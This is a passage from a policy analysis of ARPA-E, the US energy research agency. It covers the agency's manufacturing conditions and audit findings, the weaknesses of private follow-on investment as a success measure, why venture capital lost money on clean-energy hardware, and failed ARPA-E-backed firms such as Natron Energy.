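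Both arguments depend on what each company would have done without the award, which a funding total doesn't show. The agency could learn more from the 12 semifinalists that won nothing in the first round. If most of them raised the money anyway and built their pilot lines on schedule, the awards probably changed little. The case for tripling the budget would be much stronger if most stalled for lack of money while their technology was still promising. The agency could call all 12 companies, though the group is too small for reliable statistics.

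Until someone does that, LongPath looks like a better use of the programme than Thea, which had already raised $100 million from investors. LongPath was asking customers to pay for something most of them had never bought, and the award let it gather evidence that might persuade them.

### The condition that comes with the money

Whoever takes over an ARPA-E invention also has to consider where to make it. The agency requires award holders to manufacture products based on their project inventions substantially in the United States. The Department of Energy can agree to change these terms, but a company that breaks them may lose its rights to the invention.

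This protects taxpayers from paying for research that ends up supporting factories abroad, but it can also make the handoff harder. If the battery chemists find no American manufacturer and a Korean one offers to build their cells in Korea, they need the department's permission to accept. An investor who thinks overseas production would be cheaper may offer less for the company or invest elsewhere.

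ARPA-E has not been checking very closely whether companies comply. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026), an audit published in June, examined 20 awards. ARPA-E's policy calls for at least two site visits a year, but the agency could not show that any had taken place for nine of the awards. Officials confirmed that nobody had visited seven of them, citing the pandemic and a government shutdown among the reasons. They said staff had visited the other two, but they had no record of the results.

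Companies that keep ownership of an invention must also report every year, for at least ten years, on how they are using it. The 20 awards had produced 62 reported inventions, and the auditors found reports missing for six of them. ARPA-E did not verify the reports it received. The agency might therefore not notice if a company gave a false location for its factory or failed to disclose an invention.

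The auditors found no undisclosed inventions. They chose their sample by judgement, so the percentages don't generalise to ARPA-E's 1,700 projects. Their more general concern was that most manufacturing starts after an award has closed, sometimes several years after, when site visits have ended and the programme director has probably left. ARPA-E accepted the recommendation. It has updated its policy on site visits and begun checking that the products companies list in their annual reports exist.

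## What private follow-on investment shows and what it hides

ARPA-E has only recently begun checking that the products its companies report exist, so it can tell Congress little about how much of its technology people use. It does track the total private money its projects have raised. That total passed $15.2 billion in 2026, and the agency's supporters cite it more often than any other result.

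### The case for counting private money

Unlike a reviewer who gives a battery proposal a high score, a venture fund that buys $15 million of shares may lose all of that money if the battery fails. Before investing, a fund will usually look at the test data, the likely manufacturing cost and the patents. A private investment therefore suggests that somebody outside the government examined the technology and thought it could make money. It is also direct evidence on the handoff that the T2M advisers are trying to arrange.

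The figure is also available early. The National Academies' 2017 assessment found that an ARPA-E project took four years on average to produce a patent, and a first product usually takes much longer. ARPA-E has to ask Congress for money every year, and a venture round can close within months of a successful test, which gives the agency something to report while the technology is still years from having a customer.

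Patent counts are also available fairly early, but they are easier to inflate, since filing another patent is much easier than persuading someone to invest another $50 million. Norman Augustine, who chaired the committee that proposed ARPA-E, said in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020) that some organisations file four or five patents where one would do, because it impresses their funders, while some large companies avoid patents so as not to reveal their research. He gave more weight to the number of start-ups and the amount of industry investment.

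Members of Congress can understand the follow-on funding figure without technical knowledge. *ARPA-E* (2026), a lobbying sheet from the Association of American Universities, describes the $15.2 billion as more than tripling the public investment. The Department of Energy (2025) also cited follow-on funding as evidence of the agency's success, though the same request proposed cutting ARPA-E's budget by more than half.

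### What the total includes

ARPA-E's total for private follow-on investment counts "any commercial funding committed or received from other sources" once an award has taken effect, according to a footnote in *Unlocking the next source of US energy dominance*, an essay by the agency's director (Prochaska, 2026).

The definition is broad. Money counts from the day the award takes effect, when the team may not have run any experiments. The total can also include money that investors have promised but not yet paid. And the definition does not require that the money pay for the technology ARPA-E funded. If a company with three products wins an award for one of them and then raises $60 million to sell another, the definition appears to cover the full $60 million.

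ARPA-E has announced the total for private follow-on investment at intervals since at least 2013. The National Academies reported the 2016 figure. Of the other figures below, one comes from the Bipartisan Policy Center's undated notice *Advanced Research Projects Agency*, and another from the Energy Sciences Coalition (2025), which lobbies for research funding.

| When announced | Projects with private follow-on | Total raised | Average for those projects |
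|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 17 | over $450 million | about $26 million |
| 2016 | 45 | over $1.25 billion | about $28 million |
| Undated, between 2016 and 2021 | 145 | $2.9 billion | $20 million |
| 2021 | not given here | $5.4 billion | not given here |
| May 2025 | 258 | nearly $15 billion | about $58 million |
| 2026 | nearly 270 | over $15.2 billion | about $56 million |

The $15.2 billion in private money comes to about $3.60 for every dollar of the $4.2 billion that ARPA-E has awarded. At the time of the Bipartisan Policy Center's notice, when ARPA-E had awarded $2 billion, the ratio was about $1.45. It could have risen without the agency getting better at choosing projects, because the private total is cumulative. A company that won an award in 2010 can still add to the total by raising money in 2026, and nothing is ever subtracted.

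Only about 16 per cent of the 1,700 projects have raised any of this money. The share is low partly because some projects are still under way and many belong to universities that never planned to start a company. An agency that takes large risks should also expect most of its projects to attract no investor. A typical project has therefore raised nothing, even though the portfolio as a whole has raised $3.60 per dollar.

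Grist wrote that, according to the National Academies' second review, ARPA-E's spending had led to more than $20 billion in additional funding. Hiar, writing about the same review, gave $15.2 billion from private equity investors. Grist does not break its figure down. It may include money from other public programmes, which ARPA-E's definition excludes, or it may reflect confusion with the $22.3 billion total valuation that 36 ARPA-E-backed companies have reached through sales, mergers and stock market listings. Until someone publishes a breakdown, $15.2 billion is the safer number because it has a stated definition. Adding it to the $22.3 billion would count some value twice, since a company's price partly reflects what earlier investors paid to build.

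Double counting can also happen between agencies. In 2010 one start-up won awards from both ARPA-E and the Department of Energy's Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE). If both offices claim its later venture capital as follow-on funding, the same dollars will be counted twice.

### How one company can move the total

The invented portfolio below has ten projects, each with a $2.5 million award.

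| Project | Public award | Private follow-on | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery company | $2.5 million | $80 million | Builds a factory and goes bankrupt |
| Sensor company | $2.5 million | $10 million | Sells sensors to 40 utilities |
| University model of the grid | $2.5 million | $0 | Utilities download it free and use it every day |
| University membrane project | $2.5 million | $0 | Fails, and the team publishes the reason |
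| Six other projects | $15 million | $0 | Nobody continues the work |
| Whole portfolio | $25 million | $90 million | |

The portfolio has raised $3.60 for every public dollar, the same as ARPA-E. The nine projects other than the battery company have raised $10 million on $22.5 million of awards, or about 44 cents per public dollar. The bankruptcy doesn't change the total, because investors did put in the $80 million. If they had put in another $100 million to keep the factory open for one more year, the ratio would have risen to $7.60, and the portfolio would have looked more than twice as successful.

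In this example, utilities use the sensors and the grid model, which together raised $10 million. Most of the private money went into a factory that closed.

Follow-on totals still include money invested in companies that later fail. Natron Energy, an ARPA-E-backed battery firm, shut down in 2025, but the money its investors had already spent stayed in the count. A handful of firms can also account for much of a total. A 2020 study of 25 ARPA-E start-ups found $984 million in venture capital. David Danielson, one of ARPA-E's first programme directors, told Physics Today that this sum would nearly double if it included another $230 million that the study had missed for the same start-ups, and the money raised by five companies spun out of universities or a larger firm. One of the five was QuantumScape, a battery company then about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion.

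Danielson preferred to judge ARPA-E by the number of billion-dollar companies it produces. He counted three, worth $8.5 billion together, and compared this with a 19 per cent annual return on all the money taxpayers had given the agency. A few large successes may well justify a portfolio of risky research, and most of its value would probably come from them. But taxpayers received no shares in those companies, and their 2020 valuations were estimates of future sales. Danielson also worked for an investment firm that had backed ten ARPA-E start-ups, including QuantumScape.

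### Whether ARPA-E caused the investment

A company that raises $80 million after an award might have raised $60 million without it. ARPA-E's contribution would then be $20 million, but the follow-on funding total would include all $80 million. To estimate the contribution, a researcher needs to know how much similar companies raised without the award.

ARPA-E tends to choose companies that investors already like. Among start-ups in its 2010 awards, 56 per cent had raised venture capital beforehand, against 18 per cent of a group of rejected applicants. Companies that already have investors are likely to have them after the award too, which may partly explain why ARPA-E's companies do well in comparisons with ordinary start-ups. ITIF's *ARPA-E* (2017) found that they raised more private capital than other clean energy start-ups and were especially likely to be among the top 10 per cent of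 fundraisers. ITIF used this result against the first Trump administration's claim that private investors would support the projects if ARPA-E closed.

The National Academies' second review compared companies that won awards with companies that applied and lost. The winners had more patents and more follow-on funding in later years, according to Lowry's news release, which doesn't give the size of either difference. Rejected applicants are a better comparison group than start-ups in general, because they also wanted public money for risky energy research. But ARPA-E chose the winners, and if its programme directors can recognise a good company, those companies would have done better even without the agency's money.

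*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,287 American cleantech companies founded between 2005 and 2010, of which 25 won ARPA-E awards in 2010. It compares those 25 with rejected applicants that ARPA-E had publicly listed as promising, companies that EERE had funded, and companies with no link to either programme. The researchers adjusted for each company's age, field, and prior patents and venture capital, then repeated the analysis on 238 companies matched on the same characteristics.

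In the years after their awards, ARPA-E's start-ups filed patents at about twice the rate of similar companies, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. Rejected applicants and companies funded by EERE showed no such advantage.

The results for venture capital were much less clear. In the matched sample, ARPA-E's start-ups raised about 1.9 times as much as similar companies outside both programmes (the model's coefficient, β, was 0.643, and the multiple is e^β). But with so few companies, the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 5.1, so the advantage was not statistically significant. ARPA-E's start-ups also had no statistically significant advantage in survival or in the chance of a sale or stock market listing.

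The rejected applicants raised about a tenth as much as similar companies outside both programmes. Taken together, the two estimates imply that ARPA-E's start-ups raised roughly 18 times as much as the rejected ones. An award of a few million dollars is unlikely to have caused a gap that large. Some of it is probably statistical noise, and some probably reflects weaknesses in the rejected companies that the adjustments missed.

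Goldstein and colleagues offered an explanation more favourable to ARPA-E. Its applicants may have riskier or more expensive plans than other cleantech firms, which would put them at a disadvantage with investors. An award might then help the winners catch up with ordinary cleantech companies, while rejected applicants stay behind. The data fit this explanation, but they would also fit if ARPA-E had just picked the better applicants.

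### The evidence from smaller grants

The best evidence that public grants can bring in private investors comes from another Department of Energy programme, Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR). It gives small companies a first grant, up to $150,000 in 2013, for about nine months of work to show that an idea is feasible. Winners can then apply for a second grant of up to $1 million.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied the programme using the department's confidential rankings of applicants. Officials ranked the companies in each competition before they knew how many awards there would be, and a separate office set that number based partly on the budget. Competitions averaged 11 applicants and fewer than two winners. A company ranked second might therefore win in one competition and narrowly lose in another, for reasons unrelated to its quality. Howell compared companies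 just above and just below the cutoff, which is close to a randomised experiment.

An earlier version of the study, Howell (2014), found that the first grant raised a company's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent. More than two-thirds of the effect appeared within two years. Howell concluded that the effect probably didn't come from investors treating the award as a government seal of approval. The work the grant paid for is therefore the likelier explanation, since a $150,000 test can produce information for investors that nobody had before.

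The larger second grants had no measurable effect apart from a small one on patents, according to Howell's summary in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Almost 40 per cent of first-stage winners never applied for the second grant, and Howell found signs that the stronger companies were the ones dropping out. This is a warning for programmes that give previous winners more money, including SCALEUP, although SCALEUP's awards are larger and its applicants need a commercialisation partner.

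Even this study could not show whether the technology was used. A later evaluation of the same programme, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), found that the first grant also increased revenue by about 15 per cent. Howell had no data on deployment, so she used revenue as a rough guide to commercial activity.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

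The three studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. All found that winners attracted more private money than losing applicants. Only Goldstein and colleagues also compared winners with companies that had never applied, and they found no clear advantage for winners in that comparison.

Their finding is also too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Howell estimated that a grant multiplied the chance of raising venture capital by 1.9. Goldstein and colleagues estimated that ARPA-E's start-ups raised 1.9 times as much money as similar companies. These are different outcomes, so the match doesn't confirm either result. Howell could distinguish her estimate from zero because she had thousands of applicants, and 25 start-ups are too few to do that reliably. In the matched sample, the companies funded by EERE had a slightly smaller estimated advantage in venture capital than ARPA-E's,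 but theirs was statistically significant.

The programmes also fund different kinds of company. Slides on Howell's results, published by the National Academies, show that grants had the greatest effect on venture funding for very young companies and those without patents. More than half of ARPA-E's 2010 start-ups already had a patent, and more than half had venture capital. For such companies, an award would probably make less difference to whether anyone invested. But hardware companies gained more than software companies in Howell's study, which should favour ARPA-E.

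Timing may have hurt ARPA-E's first start-ups too. They were looking for money between 2011 and 2017, after many venture funds had lost interest in clean energy. An award could help a company prove its technology, but investors could still be unwilling to pay for a factory.

On this evidence, it is reasonable to think that ARPA-E brought in some private money that its companies would not otherwise have raised, but nobody has shown that it brought in most of the $15.2 billion.

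### What the measure could encourage

If Congress judges ARPA-E by follow-on funding, ARPA-E's staff have an incentive to choose projects that will raise a lot of it. None of the studies above shows a programme director choosing a project for this reason. There is evidence for some of the conditions that would make such choices likely, and some evidence against.

The most obvious risk is that the agency will favour companies investors already want. A disproportionate share of its 2010 awards went to companies that already had private investment, but Goldstein and colleagues could not tell whether staff had treated that investment as a sign of quality or had chosen the companies for other reasons. Measuring success by private follow-on funding clearly favours start-ups. In 2017 the National Academies found that start-ups held 64 per cent of the awards that had attracted such funding. Established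 companies did less well, partly because they usually pay for commercialisation out of their own budgets. If a large manufacturer uses an ARPA-E result in its own factories, the technology may reach customers sooner than a start-up's would, yet add little or nothing to the follow-on funding total.

Staff might also favour fashionable fields, where any competent company can raise money, though ARPA-E's early record counts against this inference. In 2010 solar panel companies made up a fifth of all cleantech start-ups, but ARPA-E funded only one. It funded nine in energy storage, which had 6 per cent of the start-ups. Fusion is harder to judge. Prochaska writes that there were few private fusion companies when ARPA-E entered the field in 2014, and that investors have since put $10 billion into more than 45. The agency now plans to spend $135 million on fusion in eighteen months, slightly more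 than it spent in the previous twelve years. It may be solving problems that those companies can't solve alone, but follow-on money for fusion is now easy to find.

Because the definition counts commitments, it creates an incentive to announce investments early. A company and the agency can both publicise a $100 million deal even if the investor will pay most of it only after later tests succeed. These studies contain no evidence that ARPA-E has exaggerated its total this way. Publishing the amounts committed and received separately would make any exaggeration easy to check.

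Failed experiments are probably the most undervalued result. If a team shows that a promising battery material always cracks, it may save ten other teams the trouble of trying it, but no investor will pay for the discovery. The National Academies recommended in 2017 that ARPA-E compile the lessons from all its projects, including what had not worked. Lowry reported that in 2026 a new committee again asked the agency to better measure and communicate what it learns from projects that miss their milestones. The repeated advice shows a weakness in how ARPA-E handles failure, but it doesn't prove that attention to private investment caused that weakness. Programme directors do still stop weak projects, and in one semiconductor programme they cancelled two of 14 within two years.

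Figures for follow-on funding also leave out knowledge that other people use. ARPA-E's GRID DATA programme paid for open models and data sets of the electricity system, which researchers and companies can use without investing in whoever made them. Some benefits go to competitors, so a start-up might raise nothing and close while its rivals build a successful industry on what it proved. According to Grist, the second review found that around 40 per cent of ARPA-E grants led other companies to enter a field after a start-up had shown that a technology was feasible. Cohen et al. (2026) similarly report in *America's Seed Fund* that the Department of Energy's small-business awards can stimulate innovation at related firms.

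The 2017 committee thought no single measure could capture all this. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, had told it there were "no viable metrics for judging success" at an agency seeking transformational innovations. The committee still used patents, papers and follow-on funding as early indicators, and wanted ARPA-E to track its projects for at least ten years after their awards ended. It also warned that pressure to show short-term successes would pose a significant risk to the agency's long-term mission. An agency that has to defend its budget every year will struggle to avoid that pressure, especially when private funding totals are available long before anyone knows whether the technology works in ordinary use.

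## Why venture capital lost money on energy hardware

ARPA-E's supporters count venture capital as a sign of success, but a venture fund's own backers want their money back with a profit within about ten years. Funds put more than $25 billion into clean energy start-ups between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it. Some researchers attribute the losses to a bad fit between energy hardware and venture capital, while others think too few customers wanted clean energy at the price. More patient investors could fix the bad fit but not the lack of customers.

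### How a venture fund makes money

*Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016) describes how a venture capital fund usually works. Outside investors commit money to a ten-year partnership. The fund's managers buy shares in ten to twenty young companies during the first five years and spend the other five trying to sell them. They can sell when a larger company buys the start-up or when the start-up lists on the stock market, and either event is called an exit. The managers typically charge 2 per cent a year and, once the investors have their money back, keep 20 per cent of the profit.

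Start-ups raise venture capital in stages. A seed round is usually $1 million or less. The main rounds that follow (Series A, B, C and so on) start at around $10 million and can grow to $100 million or more. If a company has no exit within three to five years of a large round, the fund will probably write it off and refuse to invest more.

Most companies in a venture fund fail, so a few have to do extremely well. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 15 companies. Ten return nothing, three return their $10 million, and one returns $30 million. Those 14 companies return $60 million of the fund's $150 million. If the fund's backers expect to triple their money, the last company has to return $390 million, or 39 times what the fund invested in it. The managers can't tell in advance which company that will be, so they want every company to have some chance of returning ten to a hundred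 times the investment. A battery company that will probably triple its investors' money, with little chance of more, may be a good business but a poor choice for the fund.

### How time and factories reduce the return

A fund that gets back M times its money after t years earns an annual return of M^(1/t) − 1. A fivefold gain over five years is about 38 per cent a year, but over 12 years it is only about 14 per cent. To earn 38 per cent a year for 12 years, the fund would have to get back almost 48 times its money. It would also still hold the shares after the partnership was due to end.

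Raising money for a first factory also shrinks the fund's share of the company. Suppose a fund pays for the battery chemists' $15 million pilot line and receives 30 per cent of their firm. The line works, and the firm now needs $200 million for a factory. New investors value the firm at $100 million before adding their own money, so they get two-thirds of it, and the first fund's share falls from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. Investors call this dilution. A software company with the same value might need only $50 million more, which would leave the fund with 20 per cent.

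| | Battery company | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| First fund's investment | $15 million for 30% | $15 million for 30% |
| Value before the next round | $100 million | $100 million |
| Money raised in the next round | $200 million | $50 million |
| First fund's share afterwards | 10% | 20% |
| Eventual sale price | $750 million | $750 million |
| First fund's proceeds | $75 million | $150 million |
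| Years until the sale | 12 | 5 |
| First fund's yearly return | 14% | 58% |

Both companies in this example succeed and sell for the same price. The first fund could have kept its 30 per cent of the battery company by paying for 30 per cent of the factory round, but that would have cost $60 million, four times its original investment. A bank loan would avoid the dilution, but banks prefer to lend for designs that already work somewhere else.

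### The first boom and bust

In the mid-2000s, clean energy looked like it could produce very large returns. US electricity prices rose 38 per cent between 2002 and 2008, and petrol prices roughly quadrupled between 1998 and 2008. Congress and several foreign governments offered subsidies, and some early solar companies had done well on the stock market. According to Clean Energy Trust, the non-profit where Gaddy worked, venture funds put $123 million into the first rounds of 16 companies in 2006 and nearly $1 billion into the first rounds of more than 100 in 2008. Total venture investment in the sector passed $5 billion in 2008 and fell to $2 billion by 2013.

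Gaddy and colleagues followed until the end of 2014 the clean energy, software and medical companies that had raised a Series A between 2006 and 2011. More than 90 per cent of the clean energy companies that raised this round after 2007 returned less than the Series A investors had put in.

Returns depended heavily on what a company made. Companies developing new materials, chemicals or manufacturing processes returned about 17 cents for each dollar of Series A money. Those that combined existing parts into new hardware, such as the electric car network Better Place, returned 5 cents. Clean energy software companies returned about $3.50. In the journal version of the study, also called *Venture Capital and Cleantech*, Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues (2017) grouped the hardware, materials and process companies as "deep technology" and found that this group had used the most capital and earned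 the lowest returns.

One company can change these figures a great deal. Google bought Nest, which makes a smart thermostat, for $3.2 billion in 2014. The sector's Series A investments from 2010 earned 45 per cent a year if Nest counts as clean energy, but lost 23 per cent a year if it counts as ordinary software.

The researchers also had to fill in a lot of missing data. Start-ups rarely disclose their ownership, so the researchers assumed that Series A investors held 12 per cent at exit in all three sectors. If hardware companies diluted their early investors more than software companies did, as in the battery example, the true gap in returns was wider. On the other hand, the researchers valued any company that had gone three years without an exit or new funding at zero. That rule is reasonable for a venture fund, but some of the hardware companies written off this way may just have been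 slow.

Gaddy and colleagues attributed the losses to four problems with companies built on new science. These companies took longer than three to five years to mature, and they often raised hundreds of millions of dollars for factories while still developing the technology. They sold into commodity markets with very thin profit margins. Potential acquirers, mainly utilities and large industrial companies, didn't want risky start-ups or wouldn't pay much for them.

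Drug start-ups are also slow and expensive, but they have corporate buyers. A pharmaceutical company will often buy one after a successful trial, years before the drug goes on sale, so the venture fund gets its money out and the larger company pays for the remaining development. Clean energy start-ups had few such buyers, as companies like Shell and BP were retreating from solar power. The difference in the data is small, though. About 6 per cent of the medical start-ups were acquired, while fewer than 4 per cent of the clean energy ones found a buyer on good terms.

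### Whether customers were the real problem

Van den Heuvel and Popp (2022) argue in *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy* that weak demand contributed more to venture capital's losses than high capital needs or long development times did. They used records of 149,358 American companies founded between 2000 and 2020 in clean energy, electric vehicles, information technology and biotechnology.

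Among clean energy companies that reached an exit, digital ones, such as those making smart sensors or battery software, had raised about $50 million after their Series A, while the others had raised $94 million. If the need for capital was the main problem, the digital companies should have kept doing well after the bust. They did well at first, but the exit rate for those that raised a Series A after 2014 fell to the low level of the rest of the sector. Investors also lost interest. A quarter of the digital energy companies founded in 2011 raised a Series A, compared with a little over 5 per cent of those founded in 2016 and 2017.

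The second test was whether investors were passing up good energy companies. If money was scarce, the few companies that got it should have been the best ones and clearly outperformed the rest. In information technology, companies founded between 2010 and 2016 that raised a Series A were 36 percentage points more likely to reach an exit than those that didn't. The difference was 12 points for digital energy companies and 3 points for other clean energy companies, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

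This second result does limited damage to Gaddy and colleagues' argument, because it tests for a shortage of money at the Series A stage and much of their argument concerns later stages. A battery company that raises its Series A easily but fails because nobody will finance a factory still lowers the exit rate of venture-backed energy companies, so a shortage of factory money would produce much the same numbers as a shortage of customers. Gaddy and colleagues have a harder time explaining the decline of the digital companies, most of which didn't need factories.

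Van den Heuvel and Popp also found an event that changed expected demand without changing the technology. In January 2010 a Republican, Scott Brown, unexpectedly won Ted Kennedy's former Senate seat. The Democrats lost their filibuster-proof majority, and a national limit on carbon emissions became very unlikely. Clean energy companies made up 4.9 per cent of companies raising a first Series A in the nine months before the election and 3.7 per cent in the nine months after. Investors also seem to have become choosier. Relative to information technology companies, clean energy companies funded in the six months before the election were 42 percentage points less likely to raise another round than those funded in the six months after.

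The design is clever, but the sample includes only about 35 clean energy companies over 18 months, and van den Heuvel and Popp knew the exit value of just three. When they widened the window from six months to nine, the difference in later funding shrank to 25 points and was no longer statistically significant. The comparison with information technology controls for changes that affected the whole economy, but not for those that affected only energy, such as the failure of the Copenhagen climate summit a month earlier and the falling price of gas.

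More demand for clean energy might not solve the scarcity of very large returns. Only 1.6 per cent of clean energy companies with a Series A returned ten times the investment or more, compared with 2.1 per cent in information technology and 2.6 per cent in biotechnology. The biggest clean energy success, Opower, returned 56 times the money, while 39 digital and biotechnology companies returned more than 100 times. A drug company has patents and a social network gets harder to leave as it grows, but a company selling electricity has little protection of either kind. A carbon price would raise the profits of clean energy companies but would not protect any one of them from competitors.

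### Cheap gas and cheap panels

Cheap gas fits the demand explanation fairly well. When fracking lowered the price of natural gas, it also lowered what a utility would pay for power from any other source. A carbon price could have offset some of that, and investors who had expected one had to lower their forecasts again when none came. Policy uncertainty has a similar effect. A company that needs eight years to build its first factory has to guess what two or three future Congresses will do, so the uncertainty most hurts the slow projects that Gaddy and colleagues thought unsuitable for venture capital anyway.

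The lack of a carbon price doesn't explain the losses on solar companies so well. Solyndra, Nanosolar and MiaSolé were trying to replace silicon with a thin film of other materials, and they lost to Chinese factories that made ordinary silicon panels very cheaply. People were already buying plenty of solar panels, and a carbon price would have made the Chinese ones more attractive too. The three companies' problem was that Chinese costs fell faster than they could build factories, which fits the explanation based on time and capital better.

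Gaddy and colleagues thought most of the companies had failed for reasons unrelated to gas prices, Chinese solar panels or the financial crisis, because some types of company did so much worse than others. That inference is weak, since Chinese panels could hurt a solar company without affecting a thermostat company. Separating the explanations properly would require a sharp rise in demand while the hardware stayed as slow and expensive as before. Weak demand was probably the main problem if venture investors then returned to the hardware and made money, but probably wasn't if they stayed away or lost money again.

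The two sides also give governments different advice. Gaddy and colleagues wanted more money for ARPA-E, patient investors and corporate partners. Van den Heuvel and Popp would first create demand, for instance with a carbon price, and only then fund companies whose products are hard to distinguish from their competitors'. They found that clean energy and electric vehicle companies with early public money were 21 percentage points more likely to raise a Series A, while those with private seed money were 11 points more likely. But among companies that raised one, early public money made no measurable difference to the chance of an exit. This is discouraging for ARPA-E, although they couldn't rule out that officials had picked different kinds of company from the start.

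### The second wave and the data centres

Venture investment returned to the sector around 2020 on a much larger scale. *Climate Tech VC Trends* (MacDonagh and Allaway, 2026), a report for the data company PitchBook, puts worldwide investment at $28.3 billion in 2020 and $60.1 billion in 2021, using a broad definition that includes food and electric vehicles. The total had fallen to $42 billion by 2024 and was $43.3 billion in 2025.

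The ten-year fund life was again part of the problem. Exits were worth $102.9 billion in 2021, mostly because electric vehicle makers went public, but only $5.9 billion in 2024. CTVC's *H1 2025 Climate Tech Investment* (2025), a newsletter summary of industry data, reported that funds' backers were five to seven years into the cycle and seeing few of the exits they were waiting for. Climate-focused funds are on course to raise less than $1 billion in 2026, down from more than $10 billion in 2021, according to PitchBook figures in Rozmaryn's opinion piece *Climate VC fundraising is on track for its worst year since 2015* (2026).

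Yet the companies themselves are raising more. Venture investment in climate technology reached $26.1 billion in the first half of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier, according to CTVC's *H1'26 climate tech funding up 55% to $26bn, thanks to data centers* (2026). Low-carbon data centres took 34 per cent of that, and two developers, DayOne and Nscale, together raised $6.5 billion. Without data centres, the total was about $17 billion, roughly what the whole sector raised in the first half of 2025, so data centres account for most of the growth.

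Data centres have also helped energy companies more directly, by buying electricity. BNEF now expects American data centres to need 194 gigawatts in 2035, 83 per cent more than it forecast in December, according to ImpactAlpha's *AI power demand revives climate tech funding* (2026). Data centre owners want power at all hours, and many have promised to use carbon-free sources. Rozmaryn gives the example of a reactor at Three Mile Island that closed in 2019 because it couldn't compete. Five years later Microsoft agreed to buy its power for 20 years, so its owners are now restarting it.

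Investors have returned to new reactors and geothermal wells, though these are as slow and expensive as anything they backed in 2008. Fusion, fission, geothermal and storage companies raised about $6.3 billion in 17 rounds in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sustainability Online's *Climate tech funding stood at $19.6 billion in Q3 2026* (2026). Some earlier investors have had an exit. The geothermal company Fervo raised $1.9 billion on the stock market in May, and the reactor company X-energy raised about $1 billion in April.

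This is the best evidence so far for the demand explanation, but it shows only that investors are willing to try again, and they were also willing in 2008. The customers are also unusual, because few buyers of electricity can sign a 20-year contract as easily as Microsoft. Some of the investors may not stay. *Data centers drive a surge in climate tech funding* (McDonnell, 2026) quotes a complaint about "a bunch of tourists" coming in.

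### Patient money and the first plant

In 2015 Bill Gates and other wealthy investors formed the Breakthrough Energy Coalition to fund early clean energy companies and wait longer for returns than a venture fund would. Gaddy and colleagues hoped that pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and large companies would follow, and some have. In July 2026 Quaise Energy, which is developing a new way to drill for geothermal heat, raised $134 million from a group that included the Japanese oil refiner Idemitsu Kosan and the power company JERA. Breakthrough Energy was among the lead investors in a $140 million round for Heron Power, a grid equipment company, in February. It is hard to say how much of the new money comes from investors prepared to wait longer, because the published totals sort investment only by stage and technology.

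They don't count first-of-a-kind plants separately either, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Latitude Media's *How the 2026 climate tech market is shaping up so far* (2026) reports Net Zero Insights' finding that money in the first half of 2026 went mainly to infrastructure that was ready to build. Net Zero Insights' data include loans as well as shares, and loans now supply about a quarter of the total, up from less than a tenth in 2021 and 2022. Series A and B rounds had been roughly flat for two years, but in the third quarter Series B rose 50 per cent to $3.6 billion. The rise is encouraging because companies often use that round to get from a pilot to a first commercial plant, though it may not last.

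Investors will now fund some very risky first plants if the plants are expected to supply steady power. Commonwealth Fusion Systems and Valar Atomics, a fission company, each raised $1 billion in the third quarter, though neither has a fleet of working power stations. But the money is going to few companies. The number of deals in the first half of the year was the lowest in five years, and the ten largest deals took 42 per cent of the funding.

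For companies that don't sell to data centres, the first plant seems about as hard to finance as it was after the first bust. In the first half of 2026, investment fell 61 per cent in carbon technology and 56 per cent in low-carbon fuels. CTVC attributed the drop in fuels to expiring American subsidies and to European buyers waiting for policy reviews in 2027. A start-up with a new jet fuel has to build an expensive factory, as a reactor company does, but it can't sell its product to data centres.

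## ARPA-E-backed companies that failed or stalled

Selling to data centres does not guarantee that a company can finance its factory. Natron Energy, a California battery firm, designed its first products for data centres and won one of ARPA-E's largest awards, but it closed in September 2025. Ambri, Envia Systems, Ogin and Makani also failed after taking ARPA-E money. These five cases are all well-known failures, so they can show why projects stop but can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

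### Natron Energy

ARPA-E first backed Natron in January 2013, when the company was called Alveo Energy. The Molecular Foundry (2013), a federal research centre whose equipment the company used, reported an award of $4 million. Natron made its electrodes from Prussian blue, a common pigment, and used a water-based electrolyte that doesn't burn. In 2020 ARPA-E gave it another $19.9 million through SCALEUP, the largest award in that programme's first round, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces $24 Million for Commercial Scaling of Battery and Methane Detection Technologies*.

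The battery worked well enough to manufacture. It stored a modest amount of energy for its size, but that matters less in a building's backup supply than in a car. By 2020 Natron had raised more than $50 million from venture funds, including Khosla Ventures and Chevron's venture arm (pv magazine, 2020). In spring 2024 it opened a factory in Holland, Michigan, after a $40 million refit. ARPA-E paid half of that, according to Energy-Storage.news.

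In June 2024 the Department of Energy cited the Michigan factory when it announced the next SCALEUP winners. Two months later Natron said it would build a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina, able to make 24 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year, but it never raised the money. Battery-News' *Natron Energy Ceases Operations* (2025) reported that the company looked for investors and orders until the end of August 2025. Natron closed on September 3, and 95 people lost their jobs.

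Grist attributed Natron's failure to Donald Trump's re-election, which dampened private interest in electric vehicles. That explanation fits poorly, since Natron's main early customers were data centres. Battery Tech's *Natron Energy to Halt Operations Amid Funding Struggles* describes a more direct problem. Natron had nearly $25 million in orders that depended on certification by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests products for safety. Yet AltEnergyMag's *Natron Energy Announces Plans for $1.4 Billion Giga-Scale Sodium-Ion Battery Manufacturing Facility* (2024) had described its batteries as the only UL-listed sodium-ion batteries on the market. The orders may have been for a newer product or needed a different certificate.

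Even with the certificate, $25 million in orders was less than 2 per cent of what the new factory would cost. Natron would also have faced competition from China, which has almost all of the world's sodium-ion manufacturing capacity, according to Latitude Media.

### Ambri

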